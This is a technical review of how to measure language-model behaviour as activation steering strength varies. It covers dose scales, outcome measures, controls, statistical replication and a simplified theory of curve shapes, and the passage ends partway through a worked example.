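# Measuring how model behaviour changes with steering strength: dose-response curves and response surfaces

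## What steering strength is and why a single setting says little

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it generates text, without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. The experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's internal state, which shifts the output towards a trait such as refusing more often or talking more about weddings. A multiplier called the steering strength, usually written α, scales the vector and is analogous to the dose in pharmacology. The output doesn't change if α is too small and becomes nonsense if it is too large. Researchers have known this since the early experiments of 2023, but few have carefully measured what happens at strengths in between, and fewer still have measured what happens when several vectors are applied at once.

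Pharmacologists plot such relations as dose-response curves, which show how an outcome changes with the dose of one substance. Industrial chemists often vary several settings together and fit response surfaces to the results. Most of these methods should also work for steering.

### From activations to a dose

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass every token through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in many early steering experiments, has a residual stream with 1,600 components.

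Steering relies on the hypothesis that models represent concepts such as honesty or anger as directions in this space. The standard recipe for finding a direction is the difference of means. Take one set of prompts that display the trait and another that display its opposite, record the residual stream at a chosen layer for each prompt, average within each set, and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

While the model generates, the experimenter replaces the residual stream h at that layer with a shifted version, which Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write as

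h ← h + αv

This invented example uses activations with only two components. Two prompts with the trait give (3, 5) and (5, 7), which average (4, 6). Two prompts with its opposite give (0, 3) and (2, 1), which average (1, 2). The steering vector is the difference between these averages, (3, 4), which has length 5. A new prompt produces h = (2, −1). At α = 0.5 the steered state is (3.5, 1), and at α = 2 it is (8, 7). A negative strength, such as α = −1, pushes the state away from the trait, to (−1, −5).

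Each extra unit of α moves the state by the same 5 units in the same direction, but behaviour may not change proportionally, because the later layers are nonlinear and the final probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. The shape of the relation between α and behaviour therefore has to be measured, since the formula alone does not give it. α also has no natural unit. Doubling v and halving α leaves the intervention unchanged, so a strength of 2 in one study may be a far larger push than a strength of 2 in another.

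### How researchers have chosen α

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced the method as activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They built each vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and called the multiplier an injection coefficient. They chose it with what they describe as a simple grid search, usually over coefficients from 3 to 20 and layers 6 to 24. The coefficient varies a good deal across their showcase examples, with 1 for a conspiracy-theory vector, 10 for anger and 15 for praise. Their list of failures includes a wedding vector at a coefficient of 100, which produced text that was about weddings but barely grammatical.

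Contrastive activation addition replaced the single pair with an average over hundreds of pairs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) applied it to seven behaviours in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. They first swept the layers with the multiplier fixed at −1 and +1, picked the layer with the largest effect, and then tried a range of multipliers at that layer. They acknowledge in their limitations section that different layers may have different best strengths, which a sweep at constant strength cannot detect.

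Later practice is more systematic but similar in kind. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) search for the best strength on a validation set and report their main results at that strength, although they also plot sweeps for some concepts. Work on combined vectors often starts from settings that suit each vector alone. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes tuning a layer and a coefficient for each trait separately, then comparing four ways of combining the vectors. One of the four uses a rule of thumb that sets the shared strength to twice the mean length of the steering vectors at that layer, rounded to a whole number.

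Using a single setting is reasonable if the aim is to find one that works, but it becomes a problem when the result is treated as a claim about the vector. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, object that evaluations typically fix one layer, one coefficient or a small hand-chosen set of both. A poor score may then mean that the vector is weak, or that it works well at a different setting. Their searches, over 20 concepts in three models, suggest that the second explanation is common. Steering worked across a wide range of layers and coefficients for some concepts, while for others a small change in either one removed most of the effect. These results make it hard to accept as a general rule the earlier report by Turner and colleagues that good settings are stable in practice and users need no new sweep for each case.

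### Two vectors that tie

Suppose a laboratory compares two vectors, A and B, that are both meant to make a model express the same trait. The table gives the percentage of answers that show the trait, using invented numbers.

| Strength α | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 10% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Vector B | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The rows must match at α = 0, because neither vector is acting. They also match at α = 4, so someone who tested only this strength would conclude that the vectors are equally effective. They differ at every other strength. A's effect appears at low strengths, levels off at half of all answers, and then declines as the text becomes incoherent. B's effect grows slowly at first and keeps increasing. A laboratory that tested only at α = 2 would therefore recommend A, and one that tested only at α = 6 would recommend B, even though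 both reported their data correctly.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found something similar in real models by testing vectors tuned on ordinary chat in agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. The usual summary is the ratio of the steering effect in the agent to the effect in chat at one strength. A ratio above 1 suggests that the agent setting amplifies steering. Pinto measured full curves of effect against strength in both settings and recomputed the ratio along them. In all five combinations of model and task that allowed the comparison, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, though five is a small sample. For one vector in Qwen2.5-7B, it went from 10.05 down to 0.84.

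Suppose, for example, that vector B gives 75% at α = 4 in a new setting, up from 50% in the old one. The whole curve may have shifted two units to the left, so that the same behaviour now needs a smaller dose, or the vector may have a larger effect at every dose. A single reading is consistent with both explanations, but they imply different choices of strength to use next.

### What a map should reveal

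A dose-response curve, or a surface for several vectors, should settle four matters that a single setting leaves open.

A single setting can't show whether the effect is monotonic, meaning that more strength always brings more of the trait. It often is, but in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the sycophancy vector of Panickssery and colleagues gave average scores of 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60 at multipliers of −1, 0 and +1, so adding the vector slightly reduced sycophancy, as subtracting it did more strongly. A drop of 0.03 on 50 test questions could be noise. Adding the vector also lowered the score when a system prompt encouraged sycophancy (0.67 to 0.63) and when one discouraged it (0.60 to 0.57), which makes noise a little less likely, though all three comparisons use the same questions. Even if the drop is real, three strengths are too few to show where the curve turns.

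Saturation is the range in which more strength no longer changes the outcome. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a model's preference for a target concept and its ability to produce a valid answer at all. Preference rose roughly linearly at small strengths, then levelled off. The ability to answer was best near zero strength and declined as strength increased in either direction. Once preference starts to level off, adding strength therefore lowers answer quality for very little extra effect.

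With two or more vectors, the map should also show whether they interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the strength of another. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tests pairs of personality vectors at a single joint dose, 2.5 of each, the maximum in that study. It labels a pair "destructive" if both traits score more than 20 points (out of 100) below what each vector achieves alone. That label is accurate for the dose tested, but a single joint dose can't show whether the same two vectors would cooperate at 1.25 each.

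The last region is breakdown, where the output stops being usable. Researchers usually track it with a coherence score, which rates whether text is fluent and on topic, regardless of the trait it shows. Panickssery and colleagues found that quality fell at large multipliers, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so they restricted their range. That was sensible for their purpose, but it doesn't show where the usable range ends. Anyone combining vectors needs to know this, because two vectors may cause breakdown together at strengths that are safe for each alone.

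### Log-odds

Percentages are an awkward scale for these comparisons because they have a floor and a ceiling. A vector that lifts a behaviour from 50% to 70% cannot do the same for one that already stands at 90%. Log-odds remove the limits. For a probability p,

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

with the natural logarithm. A probability of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. On this scale the step from 90% to 99% is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90%.

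Vector B's percentages rise by 15, 25, 25 and 15 points, but its log-odds lie on a straight line (−2.2, −1.1, 0, 1.1, 2.2). *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) reports approximately this linear pattern in Llama-3.1-8B for several personas, within a limited range of strengths.

The choice of scale also decides what counts as an interaction. Imagine that two vectors each raise a behaviour from 10% to 25% alone, and together raise it to 50%. In percentage points the pair outperforms the sum of its parts, since 10 + 15 + 15 is only 40. In log-odds each vector adds 1.1, and −2.2 + 1.1 + 1.1 is 0, or exactly 50%. So the same data show synergy on one scale and plain addition on the other, and a report of an interaction means little until it names the scale. (The term itself needs some care. Taimeskhanov and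 colleagues use "log-odds" for a different quantity, the average log-probability of a token in contexts with the trait minus its average in contexts without it.)

### Learning a surface from few experiments

Mapping one vector is manageable, but the work grows quickly when vectors are combined. Four vectors at five strengths each make 625 combinations. With 50 prompts per combination, the experimenter must generate and score 31,250 answers for one model and one choice of layer.

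In 1951 the statistician George Box and the chemist K. B. Wilson published a way round this kind of expense, which became known as response surface methodology. They were concerned with industrial processes, where every run cost time and money and theory was often too cumbersome to predict the best settings. Instead of covering a grid, they learned the surface through a sequence of small designed experiments. The experimenter makes a few runs around the current settings, chosen so that all the factors vary together and the data still separate their effects. A flat plane fitted to the results shows which direction is uphill. The experimenter moves that way and repeats. Once the surface bends too much for a plane, a few more runs allow a second-degree polynomial. For two steering strengths it is

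y = b₀ + b₁α₁ + b₂α₂ + b₁₁α₁² + b₂₂α₂² + b₁₂α₁α₂

where y is the outcome, for instance the log-odds of a trait. The squared terms describe curvature, and b₁₂ describes the interaction between the vectors. Box and Wilson knew that the polynomial was only an approximation. They used it because it is easy to estimate even when little is known about the process. For four vectors it has 15 coefficients, so in principle 15 well-chosen combinations could pin it down, though a sensible design spends more to estimate noise and to check the fit. A sudden collapse of coherence would fit badly, because a second-degree curve has no sharp edges.

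Researchers have applied parts of this programme to steering. Pinto fitted S-shaped curves for single vectors, using at least five strengths per curve. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a surface with two factors, steering strength and the number of worked examples in the prompt, and predicted held-out results with an average correlation of 0.98. They took the form of the surface from a Bayesian theory rather than using a polynomial.

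Others have searched surfaces without fitting a polynomial to them. Robertson and colleagues call performance across layers and coefficients a "response surface", and explore it with an algorithm that uses the good and bad results so far to propose each new trial. *Steer2Adapt* (2026) tunes several coefficients at once, each between −2 and 2, using up to 400 evaluations per random seed. It does this with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that estimates an unknown function and how uncertain that estimate is. Both methods look for the best setting, so they tend to run few trials where results are poor, which is where breakdown happens.

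No published study appears to have run Box and Wilson's full sequence on steering vectors, with a designed experiment over two or more strengths, a second-degree fit and a check of that fit on new settings. The reasons to try it are its record in other fields and that it needs fewer runs. Nobody has yet compared it directly with a grid or a Gaussian process search on the same vectors.

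## Setting the dose scale, the outcomes and the controls

A dose-response curve needs a dose scale, an outcome measure and a control, and all three are difficult to set for steering. The strength α has no natural unit, and different measures of behaviour can give different results. Almost any large enough perturbation also changes a model's output, whether or not the change is related to the intended trait.

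### Why the same α is a different dose elsewhere

Steering adds a vector of norm |α|‖v‖ to the residual stream, where ‖v‖ is the norm of the steering vector. How much this disturbs the model depends partly on the norm of the residual stream. Both norms differ between layers and between models, and ‖v‖ also differs between vectors.

*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses the same steering protocol on two models, but with coefficients of 8 to 14 in Llama and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma. The paper attributes the gap mainly to a difference in scaling between the two sets of directions. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, which divides each direction by its length before applying the coefficient. Larger activations in Gemma seem a more likely cause.

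Raw units can also contribute to false conclusions. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered models towards concepts such as Paris, using a raw coefficient, one fixed layer and the probability of a target word as the outcome. Across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger models appeared easier to steer. But the same raw coefficient produced a push that varied between models from 12% to 27% of the residual norm, with no clear relation to model size. They then expressed strength as a fraction of that norm, and chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts before scoring another. Steering still worked at every size, but the trend was no longer significant (+0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73), although the interval doesn't rule out a moderate trend. Correcting either the outcome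 measure or the choice of layer and strength also removed the trend, so the units were not the only cause.

### Unit length, relative dose and angle

The simplest fix is to divide each steering vector by its own length, so that α becomes the length of the added vector. This makes doses comparable between vectors at the same layer, but not across layers or models, because the residual norm differs.

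Some researchers keep the vector's original length so that, at α = 1, the push equals the average gap between the two sets of examples that produced the vector. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with vectors for emotions such as fear, argues for this scale. At the layers it used, residual norms ran from about 244 to 391 and vector norms from 33 to 59. A strength of 1 in units of the residual norm would therefore have been about seven times larger than any contrast in the data, and the paper predicts that it would produce degenerate text. This is a good reason to avoid a strength of 1 on the residual-norm scale, but a strength of about 0.15 on that scale gives the same push as α = 1 with the original vector. The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how well a vector will steer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation between the two across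 50 behaviours.

A relative dose measures the push against the residual stream. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines it as

η = |α|‖v‖ / r

where r is the average norm of the unsteered residual stream at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's own norm in place of the average, and sweeps the fraction from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

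If r is an average, its value depends on which tokens are included. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation of the norms was 12.5% of the mean over generated tokens but 140% over all prompt tokens, largely because the first token has an abnormally large norm. Including the first token makes r too large for the other tokens, so η understates their dose. It is safer to compute r from generated tokens in the setting where the vector will be applied, since norms may differ between chat and agent prompts.

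The third option is the angle. Adding v to an activation turns it towards v and usually lengthens it. Write c for the cosine of the angle between them before steering, and γ for the cosine afterwards. If v has unit length, the strength that takes an activation of norm r from c to γ is, in Aparin and Gaintseva's derivation,

α = r (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

Because c and r vary between tokens, a fixed α turns each token by a different angle, so reaching the same target angle requires setting α separately for each token.

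An example with invented numbers shows how to convert between α and η. Suppose a vector has norm 12, the typical residual norm is 80 and α = 4. The push has length 4 × 12 = 48, so η = 48/80 = 0.6. In a second model, where the vector has the same norm but the typical residual norm is 320, α = 4 gives η = 0.15. Reaching η = 0.6 there requires α = 0.6 × 320 / 12 = 16. The table shows three tokens in the first model, each with residual norm 80 and steered at η = 0.6.

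| Cosine with v before | Cosine with v after | Turn | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.38 | 34° | +6% |
| 0 | 0.51 | 31° | +17% |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 28° | +26% |

### Does the angle matter, or the length?

Methods that rotate activations usually keep the activations' length fixed, on the theory that the direction encodes the concept and that changing the length only does damage. Aparin and Gaintseva tested both claims in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used one dataset on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment, and steered at 75% of each model's depth with vectors built from 256 pairs of examples.

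To find where the concept lies, they trained linear classifiers to detect it from the activations. Setting every activation to the same length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Classifiers given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, where guessing gives about 50%. The first half of the theory therefore holds for these concepts.

The second half does less well. The researchers compared six ways of steering, including two that turn every token's activation to the same angle with the vector. One then restores the activation's original length, and the other lets it grow. At high strengths, restoring the length did more damage. The researchers then held the angle fixed and changed only the length. The table shows the results at the original length and at 1.2 times the original. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts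 ordinary text, is given as a multiple of the unsteered model's value, and the task gain is in percentage points.

| Target cosine γ | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 1.2× length | Task gain, original length | Task gain, 1.2× length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

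Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that steering needs two parameters, one for angle and one for length. Their results support this at high strengths, but perplexity there rises 83-fold in one case and 152-fold in the other, and a model is unusable after either increase. At γ = 0.3, which already gives most of the task gain, the extra length makes almost no difference. One dose number is probably enough to map the usable range, provided that the experimenter also logs the achieved angle and length. The study used one layer per model and one random seed, so the results may differ in other settings.

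### How large a useful dose is

In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a steered Claude model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Experimenters later tried the same with an open model, steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards the Eiffel Tower at layer 15, where activations have a norm of about 15. They tested a range of strengths on 50 prompts. The best strength was roughly half that norm, and the usable range around it was narrow. Even at the best setting, a judge model gave the responses about 0.75 out of 2 for mentioning the tower and about 1 out of 2 for fluency.

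The best relative dose can differ between models, so half the norm is not a general rule. The blog post *Same recipe, different curves* reports the best relative dose for a formality vector as about 0.055 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.197 in Llama-3.1-8B. The post states that relative doses transfer between models while raw coefficients do not, but its results support a weaker claim. Relative doses let researchers see that Llama needed 3.6 times the relative dose that Qwen did, but the fraction that suits one model still can't be used in the other.

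Comparisons between layers need the same caution. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scales its coefficients by the activation norm, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24. The push was the same fraction of the residual stream at both layers but 2.5 times as large in absolute terms at layer 24, where coherence collapsed. Late layers may simply tolerate less steering, perhaps because few layers remain to correct the disturbance.

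A different approach defines the dose by its effect on the output. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, chose each vector's strength so that the model's prediction loss rose by 0.5 above the unsteered level. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved. For each vector they search for the strength that gives an average divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts. For a small push of strength c along a unit vector v,

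KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction. Two pushes of equal length can therefore disturb the output by very different amounts. If vᵀFv is four times larger for vector A than for vector B, A needs only half the length to cause the same disturbance.

This makes KL a good scale for comparing a vector with its controls. It is less suitable as the main axis of a map, because it fixes in advance how much each dose disturbs the model, which is one of the things the map should show. It also depends on which neutral prompts are used and how many tokens the calculation covers. A practical compromise is to sweep η, publish α, ‖v‖ and r so that others can convert between scales, and report the KL divergence at each dose.

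### What to fix or vary on purpose

The choice of layer matters most. Raj chose layers by their effect on behaviour and found the best ones at 35% to 52% of the depth in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but at 63% to 70% in Qwen2.5. Wu and colleagues chose a layer at about 80% of the depth in every Qwen3 model they searched. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found steering more erratic in early layers, so those are a poor place to start. The experimenter should either choose one layer using separate prompts and keep it for the whole sweep, or treat the layer as a factor and run a full curve at each of several layers.

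Experimenters also have to choose which tokens to steer. *Compositional Literary Primitives* adds the vector only to the last token, Luo and colleagues add it to every token after the prompt, and Chalnev and colleagues add it to all tokens. Because η describes the push per token, these three interventions can have the same η but very different doses.

Decoding settings affect the quality of the text independently of the vector. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, lowering the temperature (the amount of randomness in choosing each token) from 1.0 to 0.5 and penalising repeated words improved fluency at the same steering strength. A breakdown point found at one temperature may therefore not hold at another. The maximum answer length also matters, because repetition often appears only in longer answers.

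The choice of prompts can shift the whole curve. When asked who it was, the Eiffel Tower model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. A prompt set full of identity questions would therefore make the best strength seem lower than it is for ordinary requests. The prompts should resemble the intended use, and the experimenter should choose them before seeing any results.

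### Which outcomes to record

Each dose needs at least four outcomes: the target behaviour, coherence, capability and next-token log-odds.

If a study is concerned with free text, it should measure the target behaviour in free text. Raj selected strengths that shifted behaviour on questions with two answer options, then had the same steered models answer open questions. A judge model scored these answers from 0 to 4 with the condition hidden. Sycophancy moved as expected, averaging 1.35 under negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. Refusal fell from 2.62 without steering to 2.25 under negative steering, but it also fell slightly under positive steering, to 2.51. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions. Raj did not check the judge against human ratings, so the smaller differences may mean little. Still, a curve drawn only from the two-option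 questions would not have shown that, in free text, both steering directions lowered refusal and raised hallucination.

Coherence should have its own column, separate from the behaviour score. Chalnev and colleagues multiply the two scores to get a single measure of quality, which is convenient for ranking methods but loses too much information for mapping a curve. A behaviour score of 0.9 with a coherence score of 0.4 gives 0.36, and so do scores of 0.6 for both, although the first case is strong steering of poor text and the second is moderate steering of better text. Coherence also needs a baseline, because the unsteered model in their experiment scored only 0.64 out of 1.

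In a dose-response experiment, it would be better to count answers that never end as incoherent than to exclude them, because they include some of the clearest failures. Raj excluded 12 of 288 matched sets because at least one answer was still running after 4,096 tokens, which is reasonable when a judge has to compare finished answers. Automatic measures that need little compute help here, because they can cover every output. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the share of repeated three-word sequences had a correlation of −0.9 with both fluency and instruction following.

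Capability here means the ability to do tasks unrelated to the steered behaviour. Raj accepted only strengths that kept estimated losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a limit. With the limit set at 3 percentage points, the steered models still lost an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several written steps. The test used only 64 problems, and only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear drop on their own, so the average is more reliable than any single result. This average loss suggests that at least one capability test should require the model to write out its reasoning.

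Next-token log-odds compare the probabilities of two possible answers before the model writes anything. If z₊ and z₋ are the scores (logits) that the model gives to the answers with and without the trait, the log-odds are z₊ − z₋. Measuring them requires no judge or random sampling, and it reveals small shifts long before they change any text. If the chance of a behaviour rises from 0.1% to 2%, its log-odds rise by 3, but a sample of 50 answers would contain no instance of it about a third of the time.

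This measure can mislead because the vector may favour an answer's letter over its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. With the original labels, the vectors raised the score of the intended answer relative to its alternative by 4.63. After the researchers reassigned the letters, the preference for the old letter was still 3.00 in one arrangement, while the preference for the intended meaning was −0.33. The old letter had the larger effect in all five rearrangements, but meaning had the larger effect overall on a different dataset, about social norms. Shuffling the letters separately for each question, both when building the vector and when testing it, should remove most of this problem.

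### What judge scores miss

Judge models usually score on a coarse scale, so they miss changes too small to change the grade. More seriously, their errors may depend on the dose. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a change to a system improves its true success rate by 2 percentage points, but the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise success in the changed system's output. The measured effect is then −0.25 points. Steered text often reads oddly, so this kind of error is quite likely. It could create a dip in a curve where the behaviour itself has none, and adding more prompts would reduce the noise in the measurement but not this bias.

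*MetaSteer* (2026) notes that steering studies usually rely on one judge, and that researchers still know too little about how reliable such judges are at scoring steered outputs. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a judge agreed with a human annotator on 94% of the sampled outputs. But Luo and colleagues' judge failed its check against human raters, with a macro-F1 of 0.562 (the average of the F1 scores for each category, where 1 is perfect). Experimenters therefore have to check their own judge on outputs from every dose, because a judge that scores normal text well may do badly on the half-broken text at the highest doses.

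The floor and ceiling of a percentage scale can make a curve look flat, for instance when a model already refuses 97% of the test prompts. Prompts on which the model always or never shows the behaviour, whatever the dose, also pull the average effect towards zero. The experimenter can find both problems with a short run at α = 0, then add prompts that produce the behaviour at intermediate rates.

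### Controls

The baseline at α = 0 should use the same code, prompts and number of samples as every other dose. Negative strengths test whether reversing the vector reverses the effect. Luo and colleagues found the desired reversal on one measure of resistance to sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, with an effect of +4.23 for their vector and −3.90 for its exact reverse. In Raj's open-ended test, however, hallucination rose with both signs, which a general disturbance of the model could cause regardless of the concept being steered.

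Random controls show what adding a vector of the same norm does when its direction has no intended meaning. Raj tested 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength against 20 random vectors each. The steering vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the average shift from the random vectors was close to zero. In *Angular Steering* (2025), rotating activations in a random plane had little or no effect in five of six models.

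Random vectors can have large individual effects even when their average effect is near zero, because they push in both directions and cancel out. Luo and colleagues matched 320 random vectors to the real one by KL divergence. None equalled its effect of 4.23, but one in twenty reached 2.35 or more. A single random vector might have been one of these, or might have had no effect at all, so the real vector should be compared with the spread of many random ones. With 20 random vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a stricter test needs more vectors.

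Random vectors are also an easy test to pass, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are almost at right angles to the real vector. A harder control keeps the original pairs of examples but swaps the "with trait" and "without trait" labels in about half of them, chosen at random, before taking the average. Luo and colleagues found that this control can be too hard, because a quarter of the resulting vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, but all four had cosines above 0.8, so they were nearly copies of it. Reporting these cosines next to the results shows how much the control vectors differed from the real one.

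### A flat curve from a bad vector

Researchers often skip the control of re-extracting the vector. *Same recipe, different curves* shows why it matters with a formality vector that had almost no effect on Mistral-7B in either direction, which at first suggested that the model resists changes in formality.

The unsteered model already scored 4.83 on a formality scale described as running from 0 to 5, so a positive dose could raise the score only slightly. That ceiling may not be strict, because the post also mentions an apparent effect of 15.6 at another layer, which is impossible on a 0-to-5 scale. Negative doses could have lowered the score a lot, but they barely changed it.

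The author then rebuilt the vector several times, each time from a random 70% of the example pairs. Rebuilt versions of a good vector should point in nearly the same direction, with cosines close to 1. The formality vectors had cosines of −0.81, −0.29 and +0.69. A sentiment vector built for the same model, with the same recipe and the same share of its data, gave 0.95 and steered the model successfully. The fault therefore lay in the formality vector, and the flat curve doesn't show how Mistral responds to a good one.

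The post calls the vector noise, which may be slightly too strong. Unrelated directions in such a large space would have cosines near zero, so −0.81 suggests that two extractions found roughly the same line and pointed opposite ways along it. A wrong sign alone would have produced a reversed curve and not a flat one, however, so the line itself was probably poor too. The post also argues that more data could not have rescued the vector. It reports Mistral's formality cosines only for the 70% samples, and the equivalent figure for Qwen rose from 0.64 to 0.97 when the share rose to 90%, so that claim remains untested. (Larger samples also overlap more, which raises the cosine by itself.)

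High agreement between re-extractions shows that a recipe is stable, but not that the vector has the effect its label describes. Low agreement between different recipes is harder to interpret. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two sentiment vectors, built for the same model by different methods, had a cosine of −0.54 but statistically equivalent effects. That could mean that several directions produce the same behaviour, or that neither vector had much effect. A short dose-response curve for each vector, with a negative dose and random controls, is more informative than the cosine alone.

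### Replication and the unit of analysis

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of uncertainty. A model gives different answers when asked the same question again, and a different but equally good set of questions would produce a different average. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the first source.

The distinction affects standard errors. Suppose an experimenter samples 10 answers to each of 50 prompts, and half of the prompts always produce the behaviour while the other half never do. With the 50 prompts as the units, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points. Treating the 500 answers as independent gives 2.2 points, which is too small because the extra answers to each prompt are always the same result and add no information.

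Using the same prompts at every dose recovers much of the lost precision. The experimenter calculates the change from α = 0 for each prompt, then takes the standard deviation of these changes, s, and divides it by the square root of the number of prompts, n:

standard error = s / √n

Pairing largely cancels out differences in how readily each prompt produces the behaviour. Wang gives figures for the same calculation when comparing two models on 164 programming problems. Without pairing, a difference has to reach about 11 percentage points to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8, and using several answers per problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

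Adding prompts usually reduces the standard error more than adding answers per prompt. Suppose the true change varies between prompts with a variance of 0.04, and random sampling adds 0.20 when each prompt gets one answer per dose. With 50 prompts and k answers per dose for each, the standard error is √((0.04 + 0.20/k)/50). That is 6.9 percentage points for one answer, 4.0 for five and 3.2 for twenty, and adding more answers per prompt can't bring it below 2.8. Asking 250 prompts once each takes as many answers as asking 50 prompts five times, but gives a standard error of 3.1 points instead of 4.0.

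Ten rewordings of one question should count once, because the model will tend to respond to them in the same way. Gao and colleagues handle a similar problem by resampling whole groups of related test items when they calculate confidence intervals. A claim about an extraction recipe also needs replication across vectors, because testing one vector on more prompts only describes that vector. Building the vector five times from different samples of examples and plotting all five curves shows how much the recipe's results vary.

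Finally, the prompts used to choose a layer or a strength shouldn't also be used for the final estimate. Raj checked the chosen settings on new data, and the average behavioural effect barely changed (12.5 points before, 12.4 after). But of the 24 steered settings that had met a strict limit of 1 percentage point of capability loss, only 9 met it again. Raj notes that limited sample sizes may explain some of the failures, since the test required confidence that the loss was within the limit, not just an average within it.

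## Curve shapes to expect from a single vector

In published dose-response curves for single steering vectors, the effect sometimes rises and levels off, sometimes rises and then falls, and sometimes follows a straight line. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the studies measured and the maximum strength they tested. Taimeskhanov and colleagues offer the most detailed theory of these shapes. They derive it for a model simple enough to solve exactly, then compare it with real models.

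### The simplified model

In this model a concept is a set of tokens, and every token belongs to exactly one concept. Lowercase letters could be one concept and capitals another. A context (the text so far) contains tokens from a single concept, but the next token may come from any. Each token has two possible probabilities, a higher one when the context shares its concept and a lower one when it doesn't. For example, the letter "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

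The network looks up a vector h for the context, multiplies h by a matrix to get a score for every token, and turns those scores into probabilities with a softmax. It has no attention or normalisation. The theory also assumes perfect training, so that the unsteered model exactly reproduces the probabilities in its data. A toy network can come very close (one reached a loss of 1.3318, where the minimum was 1.3317), but a real language model can't. The researchers also acknowledge that real contexts mix several concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed list of words.

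The steering vector v is the usual difference of means. Because the second step is linear, adding αv to h adds αM(z) to the score of each token z. Here M(z) is the average log-probability of z in contexts with the target concept, minus its average in contexts without it. If p(z) is the unsteered probability, the steered probability is

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Steering therefore multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Under the assumptions, M is positive for every target token and zero or negative for all others.

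### Why most tokens rise and then fall

The slope of a token's probability is

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) × (M(z) − average M)

where the average weights each token by its current probability. A token gains probability as long as its M is above this average. But the average rises with α, because steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M, and it eventually overtakes every token except those with the very highest M. Most tokens therefore rise to a single peak and then decline. Tokens with a lower M peak sooner, so off-target tokens always peak before target tokens, sometimes at a negative strength.

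The table shows an invented vocabulary of four words, steered towards joy. The values are percentages.

| Word | M | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecstatic | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 29 | 62 | 84 |
| happy | 1 | 9 | 15 | 24 | 36 | 28 | 14 |
| the | 0 | 60 | 63 | 58 | 32 | 9 | 2 |
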